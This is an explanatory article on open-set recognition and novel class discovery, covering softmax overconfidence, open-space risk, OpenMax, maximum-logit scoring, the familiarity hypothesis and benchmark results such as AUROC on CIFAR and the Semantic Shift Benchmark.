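# Open-Set Recognition and Novel Class Discovery in Machine Classifiers

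## What is the difference between rejecting an unknown input and discovering a new class?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sensor readings, into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. A *known class* has labelled examples in the training data, while an *unknown class* has none. Some papers call members of unknown classes "aliens". In use, a classifier may receive inputs from both known and unknown classes. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model of existing lung diseases, which has no class for COVID-19 when the first patients arrive.

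Open-set recognition and novel class discovery both deal with inputs that fit no known class. Open-set recognition rejects these inputs by letting the classifier answer "unknown". Novel class discovery sorts a collection of them into groups, each a candidate for a new class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) credits Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of open-set recognition, in 2013. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) traces discovery, the newer of the two, to a 2018 article by Hsu and colleagues.

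### How an ordinary classifier works

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks with two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier head. The feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Training is meant to give similar inputs embeddings that lie close together. From the embedding the head computes one raw score for each known class, the *logit*. A formula with the name *softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities. With K known classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class c is

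p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. The known classes share all of this probability, so none is left for "none of these", and a known class always ranks first. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 5 and 5 give the first class about 96%, and so do logits of −1, −5 and −5. An input that matches every class poorly can therefore get the same high probability as one that matches its class well.

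*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a network that labels a picture of rocks as a baseball, and a fish from outside its classes as a hammerhead shark. The paper reports that only a small fraction of such inputs get probabilities low enough for a cut-off to catch. Adding an "other" class does not solve the problem either, because nobody can collect training examples of everything the world might contain.

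### What each task receives and returns

Open-set recognition uses the same training data as ordinary classification, but the classifier must both label inputs from known classes correctly and reject all other inputs. The formal definition, which Geng and colleagues restate from Scheirer and colleagues, is based on *open space*, the region far from all the training data. The *open-space risk* is the share of the region where a classifier assigns known labels that lies in open space. A good method keeps both this risk and its errors on the training data low. As Bendale and Boult note, the definition does not specify how to measure "far", so each method needs its own measure.

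Novel class discovery starts with more data than rejection does. Besides labelled examples, it receives a set of unlabelled inputs, all from unknown classes, and must split them so that each group holds one class. Splitting inputs into groups by similarity, without labels, is called *clustering*. Clustering alone may not produce the intended classes, so discovery also uses labelled examples of other classes to learn which differences matter. In an example from Troisemaine and colleagues, a clustering program sorts photographs by dominant colour. The groups are statistically sound but useless to someone who wanted to separate birds, flowers and fish.

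Novel class discovery assumes that the unlabelled data contain only new classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Category Discovery*, called this assumption usually unrealistic and defined a task without it. In *generalized category discovery*, the unlabelled data mix known and unknown classes, and the method must assign each input to a known class or a new group. Vaze and colleagues assume that the unlabelled data include all the labelled classes as well as new ones. He, Liu and Han (2025), in *Category Discovery*, require only that the two sets of classes overlap.

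| Task | Receives in training | Returns in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (closed-set) classification | Labelled inputs from known classes | A known label for every input |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled inputs from known classes | A known label or "unknown" for each input |
| Novel class discovery | Labelled inputs from known classes, and unlabelled inputs from unknown classes only | A group for each unlabelled input |
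| Generalized category discovery | Labelled inputs from known classes, and unlabelled inputs from known and unknown classes | A known label or a new group for each unlabelled input |

The middle column shows a difference in timing. An open-set classifier first receives inputs from an unknown class when it is in use, whereas a standard discovery method already has the new inputs during training and sorts them into groups.

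The definition of a class is also less settled than the table suggests. People could label the same photographs of cars by manufacturer, model or variant, and Vaze and colleagues hold that the labelled set determines which one is meant. That works as long as the new classes are about as fine-grained as the labelled ones. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn* (2023) argues that when they are not, both discovery tasks lack a definition of "category".

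### Neighbouring tasks

*Anomaly detection* treats all normal inputs as one class and flags inputs that don't fit it, without telling the known classes apart. *Out-of-distribution detection* flags inputs unlike the training data, whether or not their class is new, so it can flag a familiar object seen through a cracked lens. *Zero-shot learning* assigns inputs to classes that had no training examples, but it needs a description of each of those classes in advance, such as a list of attributes.

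Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. Most work on out-of-distribution detection looks for new classes, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, conclude that such work addresses the same problem as open-set recognition. The two fields differ in how they test their methods. Open-set researchers usually hold out some classes of one data set as the unknowns, while out-of-distribution researchers take the unknowns from a different data set.

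Open-set recognition resembles an older method, *classification with a reject option*, in which the classifier rejects an input when its confidence is low, typically because two known classes seem about equally likely. Geng and colleagues distinguish the two because the older method still assumes that every input belongs to some known class.

### Four events of a fourth kind

In an invented example, a satellite sensor's classifier has three known classes of heat event: missile launch, space launch and wildfire. Each embedding has two numbers, (a, b), though real embeddings often have hundreds. A typical missile launch lies at (4, 0), a typical space launch at (0, 4) and a typical wildfire at (−4, 0). The logit for missile launch is a, for space launch b, and for wildfire −a. A typical missile launch therefore has logits of 4, 0 and −4, and softmax gives "missile launch" a probability of 98%.

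The sensor now records four events of a fourth kind. Three programs process them: the closed-set classifier just described, a version of it that can reject inputs, and a discovery method.

| Event | Embedding | Closed-set classifier | Distance to nearest typical event | Rejecting classifier | Discovery method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −5) | Missile launch, 88% | 5.8 | Unknown | Group A |
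| 2 | (1.5, −5) | Missile launch, 95% | 5.6 | Unknown | Group A |
| 3 | (2, −4.5) | Missile launch, 98% | 4.9 | Unknown | Group A |
| 4 | (−0.5, −5) | Wildfire, 73% | 6.1 | Unknown | Group A |

The closed-set classifier labels three of the events as missile launches and one as a wildfire. Event 3 gets the same 98% score as a typical missile launch, although it lies far from every event in the training data. A reject option with a 90% cut-off would reject events 1 and 4 and accept events 2 and 3 as missile launches.

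The rejecting classifier in the table uses distance, one of many possible scoring rules, and labels an event "unknown" when it lies more than 3 from all three typical events. If open space also starts at that distance, the classifier assigns known labels only within three discs, which contain no open space. The closed-set classifier assigns known labels across the whole plane, nearly all of which is open space.

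The discovery method receives the four events together, along with the labelled examples and an instruction to look for one new class. The four events are within 2.6 of one another and at least 4.9 from any typical known event, so an algorithm that groups nearby events puts them in one group.

### Two kinds of error

A rejecting classifier's *false-alarm rate* is the share of known-class inputs that it wrongly rejects as unknown, and its *miss rate* is the share of unknown-class inputs that it wrongly accepts as known.

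Suppose the sensor also records twenty events from its known classes in the same week. One is an unusually large wildfire at (−6, 2.5), which lies 3.2 from the typical wildfire; the other nineteen lie within 3 of a typical event. With a cut-off of 3, the rejecting classifier rejects the large wildfire and all four new events, so its false-alarm rate is 1 in 20, or 5%, and its miss rate is zero. If the cut-off is raised to 5, the classifier accepts the wildfire correctly but also accepts event 3 as a missile launch. The false-alarm rate then falls to zero and the miss rate rises to 1 in 4, or 25%.

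Whether a false alarm or a miss is worse depends on the job. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey of freshwater insects in which a scientist examines every alarm. A false alarm wastes some of the scientist's time, while a miss counts a new species as a known one and can lead to a wrong conclusion about the environment. An operator can choose a tolerable false-alarm rate using only known-class data, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains, but balancing that rate against misses requires examples of unknown inputs, which the operator lacks.

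Papers on this subject use "false positive" for opposite errors. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count known inputs as positive, so their false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count unknown inputs as positive, so their false positive is a known input that the detector rejects. Liu and colleagues also use the phrase in this second sense.

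Papers differ on whether known or unknown inputs count as positive, so similar false-positive rates can measure different errors. Liang and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both test the same simple rule, the highest softmax probability, on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. Both report its false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. The 34.7% that Liang and colleagues report against one set of unknown images is a miss rate, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 34.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues report as an average over several sets is a false-alarm rate, at a miss rate of 5%. Recent papers still differ on this. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts known inputs as positive, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) counts the anomalous ones.

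### What "unknown" and "group A" leave out

The label "unknown" means only that an event is unlike the known classes, and "Group A" means that the four events are also similar to one another. You can't tell from either label whether the events are dangerous. They might be flares at a new gas field or tests of a new weapon, and given the same embeddings, all three programs would return the results in the table either way.

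The label "group A" has no inherent meaning either. Labelled examples tie the output "wildfire" to wildfires, but *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) points out that the outputs for new classes are interchangeable. Two new groups, A and B, could swap names without loss. Someone has to look at the events, or at other evidence about them, to determine what each group means. The names of the research fields can obscure this. Yang and colleagues observe that anomaly detection tends to treat an odd input as an error, a fraud or an attack, while novelty detection treats it as something to learn from. That attitude comes from the people who use the method, since the score doesn't support one interpretation over the other.

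Rejection allows a faster response than grouping because it needs only one input. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a self-driving car slows down or stops for an object outside its classes. Grouping needs several inputs, and Vaze and colleagues compare it to an infant in a car who forms the category "bicycle" after seeing a number of bicycles. A variant that He and colleagues list as "on-the-fly" discovery assigns new categories instantly, one input at a time, but an operator learns little more from a group with one member than from the label "unknown". The sensor could send event 1 to an analyst as soon as it appeared, while evidence that a new kind of event was recurring could only build up with events 2, 3 and 4.

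Systems that use both methods therefore store what they reject in a *rejected pool* and group it later. In the example, with the cut-off at 3, the pool holds the four new events and the large wildfire. Novel class discovery assumes that every event in the pool is new, so it would have to put the wildfire in group A or in a group of its own. Generalized category discovery can put it back among the wildfires.

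## How does a classifier decide that an input belongs to no known class?

A rejecting classifier computes a score for each input and compares it with a cut-off. The satellite example used the distance to the nearest typical event, with a cut-off of 3. Other methods score an input by its logits, or by how well a second network can rebuild it. The choice of score determines which unknown inputs the classifier can detect.

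### Open-space risk as a formula

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, consider one class at a time. Let f(x) equal 1 wherever the classifier assigns the class to an input x, and 0 everywhere else. Their formula for open-space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here S is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and O is the open space inside that ball. Each integral measures the volume in which f equals 1, so the numerator is the volume of open space that receives the class label, and the denominator is the total volume that receives it.

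Low open-space risk is not enough, because a classifier that accepted only inputs almost identical to its training examples would reject most new members of the class. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ is a constant that sets how much this error counts.

An ordinary linear classifier does badly on the first term because it separates one class from the others with a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and gives everything on one side that class's label, however far away it is. In an example from Scheirer and colleagues, a boundary separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon falls on the dog side, so the classifier labels it a dog.

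The size of the problem follows from simple geometry. Draw a ball of radius r around the training data and a much larger ball of radius R around the same centre. The boundary cuts through both, and the classifier labels everything on the dog side. The share of this labelled region that lies outside the small ball is roughly

1 − (r/R)^d

where d is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions and a large ball ten times as wide as the small one, the share is 99%. With ten dimensions, a ball only twice as wide already gives 99.9%. As R grows, the risk tends to 1.

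To address this, Scheirer and colleagues proposed the *1-vs-set machine*, which adds a second boundary parallel to the first and accepts only inputs between the two. They put the risk of this slab at zero because the share of the ball it fills approaches zero as the ball grows. That calculation compares the slab with the whole ball, whereas their formula compares labelled open space with the labelled region. Under the formula, the slab's risk would still tend to 1 in two or more dimensions, because the slab has no ends. They call the formula only one possible definition. Limiting the region in every direction requires a different kind of rule, such as a maximum distance from known examples.

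### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's OpenMax applies such a distance rule to a network that is already trained. It replaces the network's final softmax and measures distance between *activation vectors*, the paper's term for lists of logits with one logit per class. Related classes tend to get high logits together. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. An unknown input may raise the hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern.

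Two steps take place before the classifier goes into use:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's *mean activation vector*.
2. Measure how far each of these examples lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution, a curve for describing extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult use the 20 largest.

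The fitted curve gives the probability that an input at distance d from the mean of class j is an outlier for that class:

F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ_j)/λ_j]^κ_j)

The fit sets the three constants: τ_j shifts the curve, λ_j stretches it and κ_j changes its shape. Each class has its own curve because some classes vary more than others, so one distance cut-off would not suit them all.

Three more steps follow for each new input:

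3. Take the ten highest logits and multiply each by a weight. For the i-th highest, the weight is ω_i = 1 − [(10 − i)/10] × F_i(d_i), where d_i is the distance to that class's mean. The highest logit can lose up to 90% of its value, while the tenth loses nothing.
4. Add up everything removed from the logits. The total is the score for a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a second cut-off.

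The algorithm printed in the paper has the exponential term alone where F belongs, which would reduce the logits of typical inputs instead of outliers. According to the accompanying text, the weight uses the cumulative Weibull probability, which is F.

For example, suppose a classifier has three classes and revises all three logits, so the fractions in step 3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An input has logits of 10, 2 and 1, and lies far from the mean of its top class (F = 0.9) and even farther from the mean of the second (F = 1). The weights are then 0.4, 0.67 and 1. The logits fall to 4, 1.33 and 1, and "unknown" gets the total removed, 6 + 0.67 = 6.67. Softmax gives "unknown" a probability of 93% and the top class 6%, so the classifier rejects the input. If the input had been close to both means, with F near 0, the logits would have barely changed and the top class would have kept over 99.9%.

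OpenMax needs no unknown inputs to compute its means or curves, but Bendale and Boult recommend using a sample of unknown inputs to choose its settings. The most important setting is the number of distances used in the Weibull fit. When they used more than 20, OpenMax rejected more unknown images but also rejected too many known ones.

Bendale and Boult prove that a cut-off on the "unknown" probability limits open-space risk. The proof concerns distance between activation vectors, so it does not guarantee that the classifier will reject an unknown input whose activation vector lies close to a known class's mean. They expect such inputs from unknown classes that differ only slightly from known ones, such as another species of shark. Small objects can produce weak logits in a familiar pattern, which is one reason for the second cut-off.

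Later versions of OpenMax differ in where they measure distance. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), for example, applies it to embeddings, one layer before the logits. At either layer, OpenMax uses features the network has already learned, and *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that it does not improve them. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) judge in *COSTARR* that OpenMax did little better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier with a cut-off.

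### Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit

The simplest cut-off applies to the *maximum softmax probability*, the probability of the top-ranked class. The *maximum logit score* uses the top logit instead, before softmax. Two inputs to a three-class classifier show the difference:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 99.95%, 0.03%, 0.01% | 99.95% | 10 |
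| 4, −4, −5 | 99.95%, 0.03%, 0.01% | 99.95% | 4 |

Each logit in the second row is 6 lower than the one above it. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so no cut-off on those probabilities can separate the two inputs. A cut-off of 7 on the maximum logit accepts the first input and rejects the second.

Apart from a constant, the logit for a class is the dot product of the class's weight vector and the embedding. This equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A low maximum logit can therefore mean that the embedding points away from every class, or that it is short. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), which proposed the maximum logit score for this task, found that softmax noticeably weakened a network's ability to tell known from unknown inputs. It also found that the embedding's length alone, without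 the class weights, worked remarkably well as a score.

In the satellite example, typical events have a maximum logit of 4, while the four new events have maximum logits of 1, 1.5, 2 and 0.5. A cut-off of 3 rejects all four. It also accepts the large wildfire, whose logit is 6, although the distance rule rejected it. But an event at (6, −10) would also be accepted, because its missile-launch logit is 6, even though it lies more than 10 from a typical missile launch. A cut-off on the logit moves the flat boundary outwards, but the accepted region beyond it is still unbounded, so open-space risk remains.

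Unknown inputs do not always have short embeddings. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes PostMax, which divides the maximum logit by the embedding's length because its designers found longer embeddings for unknown inputs on large data sets. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern, and note that lengths also vary between known classes. In their tests on five networks, the maximum softmax probability beat the maximum logit on all four sets of unknown images, by a measure that also requires the classifier to label known inputs correctly. Logits therefore do not always work better, even though softmax discards information.

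### Prototypes, reciprocal points and reconstruction

Distance-to-prototype methods represent each class by a typical embedding, usually the average of its examples. The novelty score of an input with embedding e is its distance to the nearest class average, or the smallest value of ‖e − μₖ‖ across the K classes. A cut-off on this score limits each class to a ball, as in the satellite example. The method works best when each class forms a compact group, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) therefore also trains the network on distances, so that members of a class gather around a common point and overlap less with unknown inputs.

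Other methods combine distances with the classifier head's output. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) converts the distances into class probabilities and checks whether they agree with those from the head. *GHOST* (2025) stores the mean and standard deviation of every feature for every class and uses them to adjust the logits, so a deviation of a given size can count for more in a feature that varies little within the class.

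Adversarial reciprocal points learning (ARPL) reverses the prototype idea. For each class, it learns a *reciprocal point* that represents what the class is not, and training pushes members of the class away from that point. The full version also trains a second network to generate fake unknown inputs near the centre of the embedding space, where real unknowns often fall. The classifier learns to keep known classes out of this area. How well this works depends on where real unknowns fall, since the fake ones are only a guess at them.

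Reconstruction methods train a network to compress known inputs and rebuild them. An input that the network rebuilds badly gets a high novelty score, on the assumption that the network has learned to preserve only the patterns found in known inputs. If the network learns to copy almost anything, it will rebuild unknown inputs well too, and the score will no longer distinguish them from known ones.

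### The familiarity hypothesis

The maximum logit can reveal unknown inputs even though nobody trained the network to recognise novelty. In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the *familiarity hypothesis*, that the score works mainly because unknown inputs lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones.

Each number in an embedding measures how strongly some learned feature is present. A network that learns to tell dogs from buses may develop features for fur and for windows. A picture of an octopus contains neither, so the dog and bus logits both stay low and the classifier rejects it. The network doesn't need a feature for suckers to do this, and such a feature wouldn't have helped it tell dogs from buses.

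Dietterich and Guyer began by counting active features. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and tested it on all ten. Images from the known classes activated about ten features above a set level, while images from the other four activated about six.

They next examined which features caused the drop in the maximum logit. They trained a classifier on eight classes of photographs, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including buses, cats and sofas. To find features that respond to the object and not its background, they blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which activations changed. They then compared each feature's contribution to the top logit with its average contribution for known images of that class.

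For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, these contributions fell by about 7.5. Of this drop, 6.2 came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class, and 1.1 came from features that respond when the object is missing and count against the class. Across all 857 unknown images, missing object features explained nearly all the variation in the score.

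This is good evidence about the maximum logit but weaker evidence about the network as a whole. The experiment breaks down only that score, and an embedding could still contain signs of novelty that the score leaves out.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unknown-class input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known-class input. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

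- The maximum logit should beat *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance to a class average in units of the data's own spread. Mahalanobis distance uses every feature for every class, while the logit gives most weight to the features that matter for the class in question. On CIFAR-10 the maximum logit reached 0.88 and Mahalanobis distance 0.60.
- Hiding a known object should make it look unknown. Blurring the objects in known-class photographs lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
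- Training on extra classes should help, because it gives the network more informative features. With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding 80 other classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

Blurring tests the hypothesis most directly because it removes familiar features without adding a new object. The gain from extra classes is harder to interpret, because richer features could also help a network detect novelty directly. However, Dietterich and Guyer found that unknown images still activated fewer features after the extra training.

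### Novel inputs that pass as known

If the hypothesis is right, a classifier will accept a new kind of object as known whenever the object has enough features of a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers mistake new categories, with high confidence, for the known ones they closely resemble. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report that stronger feature extractors can make the problem worse. They propose checking whether there is enough evidence for the particular class that the network predicts, instead of applying one cut-off to a general score.

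A picture that contains both a known and an unknown object will probably also be accepted as a known class. The known object supplies the familiar features that keep the maximum logit high, and the unknown object does not affect the score. Where such scenes are common, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the individual objects first and scoring each separately.

An input is hardest to recognize as new when it differs from known classes only in a feature that the network never learned to represent. Suppose a new weapon heats and cools like an ordinary missile launch but flickers unusually. If the sensor's network has learned nothing about flicker, it will give the event the embedding (4, 0), the same as a typical missile launch. Any classifier that scores only the embedding will then accept the event, wherever the operator sets the cut-off.

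Deliberate manipulation is another potential weakness of familiarity-based scores, as Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, explain.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports two experiments with results consistent with the hypothesis. In one, a network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble rejecting handwritten characters than random noise. In the other, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had more trouble rejecting unknown photographs that were shrunk to fit than ones that were cropped, which lose more of their overall structure. The paper attributes both results to the number of familiar features that remain. The results are only weak support, though, because inputs that resemble the training data would be harder to reject under almost any explanation.

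A more informative test is to add a measure of novelty and see whether it catches inputs that familiarity misses. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) did this for anomaly detection in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*. Their familiarity score is the distance from an input's embedding to the two nearest training examples. Their novelty score uses a type of network whose calculation for any one input reduces to a single set of weights. These weights show which parts of the input the network used. The less they match the input, the more of the input the network has left unexplained, and the higher the novelty score.

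Combining the two scores cut missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks, but the gain varied with the kind of anomaly. The earlier method with the best average across all the data sets uses familiarity alone. On photographs of manufactured goods with small defects, its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.893 for the combined score. On pictures of cars, the combined score was slightly lower, at 0.905 against 0.908. This difference fits the hypothesis, since a scratched product keeps nearly all its familiar features. But PatchCore, an older method that checks each small region of a photograph for familiar features, reached 0.991 on the defects, so a familiarity score can catch them too if it works at a fine enough scale. The gains from the combined score still suggest that a detector that re-examines the input can partly overcome the limits of familiarity.

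Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that the embedding contains evidence of novelty that the classifier head discards. To compute a logit, the head multiplies each feature by a weight, and many of the weights for any one class are close to zero. An unknown input may strongly activate features that the class normally doesn't use, but the near-zero weights remove most of their effect. In one network, known images of a particular class had an average logit of 8.96. The unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14, so the logit barely separated the two groups.

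COSTARR compares an input's original and weighted features with the averages for the predicted class, then multiplies the similarity by a rescaled logit to get a score. On one set of images, the score averaged 0.65 for inputs from known classes and 0.37 for inputs from unknown ones.

Removing parts of the method mattered more on ResNet-50, an older network, than on Hiera, a newer one. Each version was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it accepted and correctly labelled known images while rejecting unknown pictures of plants. On ResNet-50, weighted features alone scored 0.43, original features alone 0.75 and the full method 0.77. On Hiera, the same versions scored 0.853, 0.854 and 0.856, so the discarded information made almost no difference. The large gap on ResNet-50 is hard to interpret because the reduced versions also chose the class by similarity, and mislabelled known images may account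 for part of the drop in their scores.

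## How well do rejection methods do on open-set benchmarks?

To test a rejecting classifier, researchers need inputs from classes absent from its training. They usually get these inputs by holding out some classes of an ordinary labelled data set. They train the classifier on the remaining classes, give it images from both groups, and measure how well its novelty score separates the two.

Six tests of this kind became standard. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, six known and four hidden. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 combine four known classes from CIFAR-10 with 10 or 50 hidden ones from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet, the hardest, has 20 known and 180 hidden classes of small photographs. Scores depend on which classes are hidden, so researchers usually average over several choices.

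### What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

Most papers report AUROC. If every unknown-class input is paired with every known-class input, AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the unknown-class input has the higher rejection score.

Suppose two detectors each score twenty known events and four new ones from the satellite sensor, which makes 80 pairs.

- Detector A ranks three of the new events above all twenty known events, and the fourth above only four of them. The new event wins 60 + 4 = 64 pairs, so the AUROC is 64/80, or 0.80.
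- Detector B ranks each new event above sixteen known events and below the other four. The new event again wins 4 × 16 = 64 pairs, and the AUROC is again 0.80.

An operator who tolerates a false-alarm rate of 5% can allow one false alarm among the twenty known events. At the cut-off that gives this rate, detector A misses one in four new events and detector B misses all of them. AUROC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, including many that no operator would choose.

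AUROC also doesn't measure whether the known inputs get the right labels. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024) therefore added a second measure, the rate of correct labels when the cut-off accepts 95% of known inputs. On TinyImageNet, ARPL with its fake unknown inputs had a slightly higher AUROC than an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum logit, 0.640 against 0.629. But ARPL's rate of correct labels was 17%, against 53% for the ordinary classifier.

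### Ordinary accuracy and AUROC

In *Open-Set Recognition*, a 2022 conference paper, Sagar Vaze and three colleagues at Oxford found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained a small network on the standard tests in three ways: as an ordinary classifier, with ARPL, and with ARPL plus fake unknown inputs. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The data sets themselves may account for part of this, since digits are easier than photographs on both measures.

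The team's second comparison avoids that problem. It uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and networks of many designs that all classify the same 1,000 classes. The correlation was 0.88 when the hidden classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Among ResNets, one family of networks, the correlations rose to 0.99 and 1.00.

The Oxford team offers *calibration* as an explanation for the correlation. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 80%. More accurate networks should be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign that something is wrong. However, calibration describes only inputs from known classes and does not limit a network's confidence on other inputs. The argument therefore makes the correlation plausible but does not prove it.

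If accuracy and AUROC rise together, better ordinary training should improve rejection. The team trained the standard network for longer, varied the training images more and softened the training labels slightly. They also scored each input by its maximum logit instead of its maximum softmax probability.

| Test | Known / hidden classes | AUROC of the old softmax baseline | Best earlier published AUROC | AUROC of the improved baseline |
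|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 0.978 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 0.886 | 0.967 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 0.816 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 0.805 | 0.955 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 0.577 | 0.793 | 0.830 |

The improved baseline beat the best published figures on four of the six tests. Most of the gain came from training. On TinyImageNet, training alone raised the AUROC from 0.577 to 0.827, and the switch to logits added only 0.003. With the same improved training, ARPL's average AUROC was almost identical to the baseline's. Earlier papers had often compared a carefully trained new method with a poorly trained baseline, and many did not report accuracy on known classes. Some of the progress they claimed was probably ordinary progress in image classification.

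### Openness and the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Researchers used to rate the difficulty of a test by its *openness*, a measure from Scheirer and colleagues. In its usual form, with K known classes and U hidden ones, it is

1 − √[2K / (2K + U)]

Openness is 0 when there are no hidden classes and approaches 1 as their number grows. It is 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.63 for CIFAR+50. Yet the improved baseline scores higher on CIFAR+50, because openness is based on the number of hidden classes and not on how much they resemble the known ones.

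On ImageNet, the Oxford team tested first 1,000 and then 10,000 randomly chosen hidden classes. The increase raised openness, as calculated by the formula, from 0.18 to 0.59, but lowered AUROC by only about 0.006. When the team kept the number of hidden classes at 1,000 and replaced dissimilar ones with classes similar to the training classes, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.06.

Another weakness of the small data sets is that a classifier could reject new classes by background or colour alone, without using the features that make them new. A classifier for CIFAR+10, for example, might learn aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries, and then have to reject bees, porcupines and babies. *Open-Set Recognition* proposed the *Semantic Shift Benchmark* (SSB) to test for new classes more directly. SSB sorts hidden classes by their similarity to the known ones.

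For ImageNet, the team measured similarity using the data set's class tree, which places "elephant" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "vertebrate". They added up the path lengths through the tree from each candidate class to all 1,000 known classes. The 1,000 candidates with the longest totals became the easy split, and the 1,000 with the shortest became the hard split. Three further sets cover bird species, car models and aircraft variants. For these, similarity depends on labelled features, such as the shape of a bird's bill.

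The maximum logit achieved an AUROC of 0.883 on the easy bird split and 0.793 on the harder one. On ImageNet, it achieved 0.787 on the easy split and 0.728 on the harder one. ARPL did slightly better on ImageNet, at 0.793 and 0.740, but worse on birds. Both methods did much worse on these benchmarks than on most of the older ones.

### Later tests of the accuracy link

Other studies mostly reproduced the strong baseline. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), two of whom also worked on the original, used a different network, ResNet-18, and got an AUROC of 0.925 on CIFAR-10 and 0.813 on TinyImageNet. Brignac and Mahalanobis got much lower figures with ResNet-18, 0.748 and 0.629. Their CIFAR-10 test used different splits, which always treated the vehicles as the unknown classes, but that doesn't explain the gap on TinyImageNet. Small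 differences in training may affect the scores a great deal.

The rule that better accuracy brings better rejection also has exceptions. In *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained seven networks on TinyImageNet with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and with MixUp, which blends two images. Both techniques raised accuracy but lowered AUROC on all seven networks. On VGG-16, CutMix raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.3% but lowered AUROC from 0.808 to 0.750. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to weaker features and logits, which bring known inputs closer to unknown ones. Techniques that alter one image at a time usually improved both measures a little.

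The damage varies with the network and the test. ResNet-18 lost only 0.002 with MixUp in that study. Wang and colleagues also tried MixUp on ResNet-18 and found no loss on the standard open-set tests, but the network's average AUROC against images from other data sets fell from 0.944 to 0.866.

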